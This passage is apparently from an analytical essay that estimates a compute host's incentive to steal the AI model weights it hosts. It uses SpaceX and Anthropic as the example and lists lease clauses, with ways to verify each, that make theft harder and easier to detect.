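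A lab therefore gains more from making theft difficult and easy to detect than from negotiating a higher limit on damages. The formula leaves out that executives may fear prison more than a fine on their company, and that many wouldn't steal at any price. But managers who are too confident that they won't be caught will act on their own estimate of p rather than the true one.

A technician acting alone hasn't signed the lab's contract and couldn't pay a billion dollars in damages. A bribe of a few million might outweigh the loss of the job, so deterrence depends on the threat of prison and the chance of getting caught.

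### How much SpaceX would lose

Anthropic's rent is the most obvious part of R, since SpaceX would presumably lose its largest customer if Anthropic caught it stealing. But SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily redeploy the capacity, and the easier that is, the less the rent deters theft.

If another tenant moved in after three months at the same price, SpaceX would lose $9.3 billion in rent. If the machines stood empty for a year, it would lose $37.2 billion. Both sums are far below the $180 billion in the first case. In the case with encryption and a 10 percent chance of getting caught, losing a year's rent would be enough by itself, but losing three months' rent would fall almost $11 billion short, and damages and lost reputation would have to make up the difference. The rent figures somewhat overstate SpaceX's loss because idle machines use less electricity.

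SpaceX may not want another tenant. Musk said the lease was short because SpaceX might need the computing power back, Stocktwits reported. If SpaceX planned to use the machines for Grok, it would lose less by driving Anthropic out and would have more use for a stolen model.

There are two good reasons to doubt the redeployment claim. SpaceX's lawyers were arguing that the company didn't depend on Anthropic, so they had an incentive to make a replacement sound easy to find. They were also describing an ordinary end to the agreements. If the agreements ended over a proven theft, the most likely replacements would be other AI companies, which would have a strong reason to rent elsewhere.

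SpaceX's existing tenants might leave too. Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI are due to pay it a combined $4.2 billion or so a month, or about $50 billion a year. If all three left and SpaceX couldn't replace them for a year, R would be several times larger than in the three-month case. SpaceX would lose this revenue only if the theft became public. A confidential settlement would protect its reputation and might also suit Anthropic, which would otherwise have to explain the theft to its own customers. A lab that wants the risk to its host's reputation to deter theft shouldn't agree in advance to keep a theft secret.

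### Clauses worth insisting on

Anthropic can ask for better terms without waiting for a new lease. It has already amended its agreements with SpaceX, and each amendment was a chance to add a clause. Most of the clauses below make theft harder to commit or easier to detect, and only one is about money. Each needs proof that the lab or its auditor can check independently of the host.

| Clause | Proof of compliance |
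|---|---|
| Nobody at the host may access the weights without the lab's written approval, and nobody who works on the host's own models may maintain the lab's servers | Recent attestation reports, login records sent to the lab as they happen, and a list of approved staff that an outside auditor has compared with the payroll |
| The lab and its auditor may inspect servers, racks and records at short notice | Dated inspection reports with seal numbers, including some from unannounced visits |
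| The host reports any suspected access within 24 hours and stops deleting records | A timed rehearsal using a harmless test incident, and the actual retention settings |
| The lab may share the host's evidence with regulators and outside investigators | A sample set of records that the auditor has received and can read |
| The host reports government demands where the law allows, and the lab keeps the decryption keys | Regular signed statements from the host, and the key service's own log |
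| The lab can remove its weights before a new owner, lender or affiliate takes control | A rehearsed removal, with logs showing that the old servers can no longer get a key |
| No limit on damages applies to deliberate theft, and missing logs count against the host | The signed text, and insurance or a bank guarantee for losses the host might be unable to pay |
| The host destroys every copy of the weights when the lease ends, unless investigators need it | Drive serial numbers matched to shredding that the lab's staff watched, and a record that the lab destroyed the keys |
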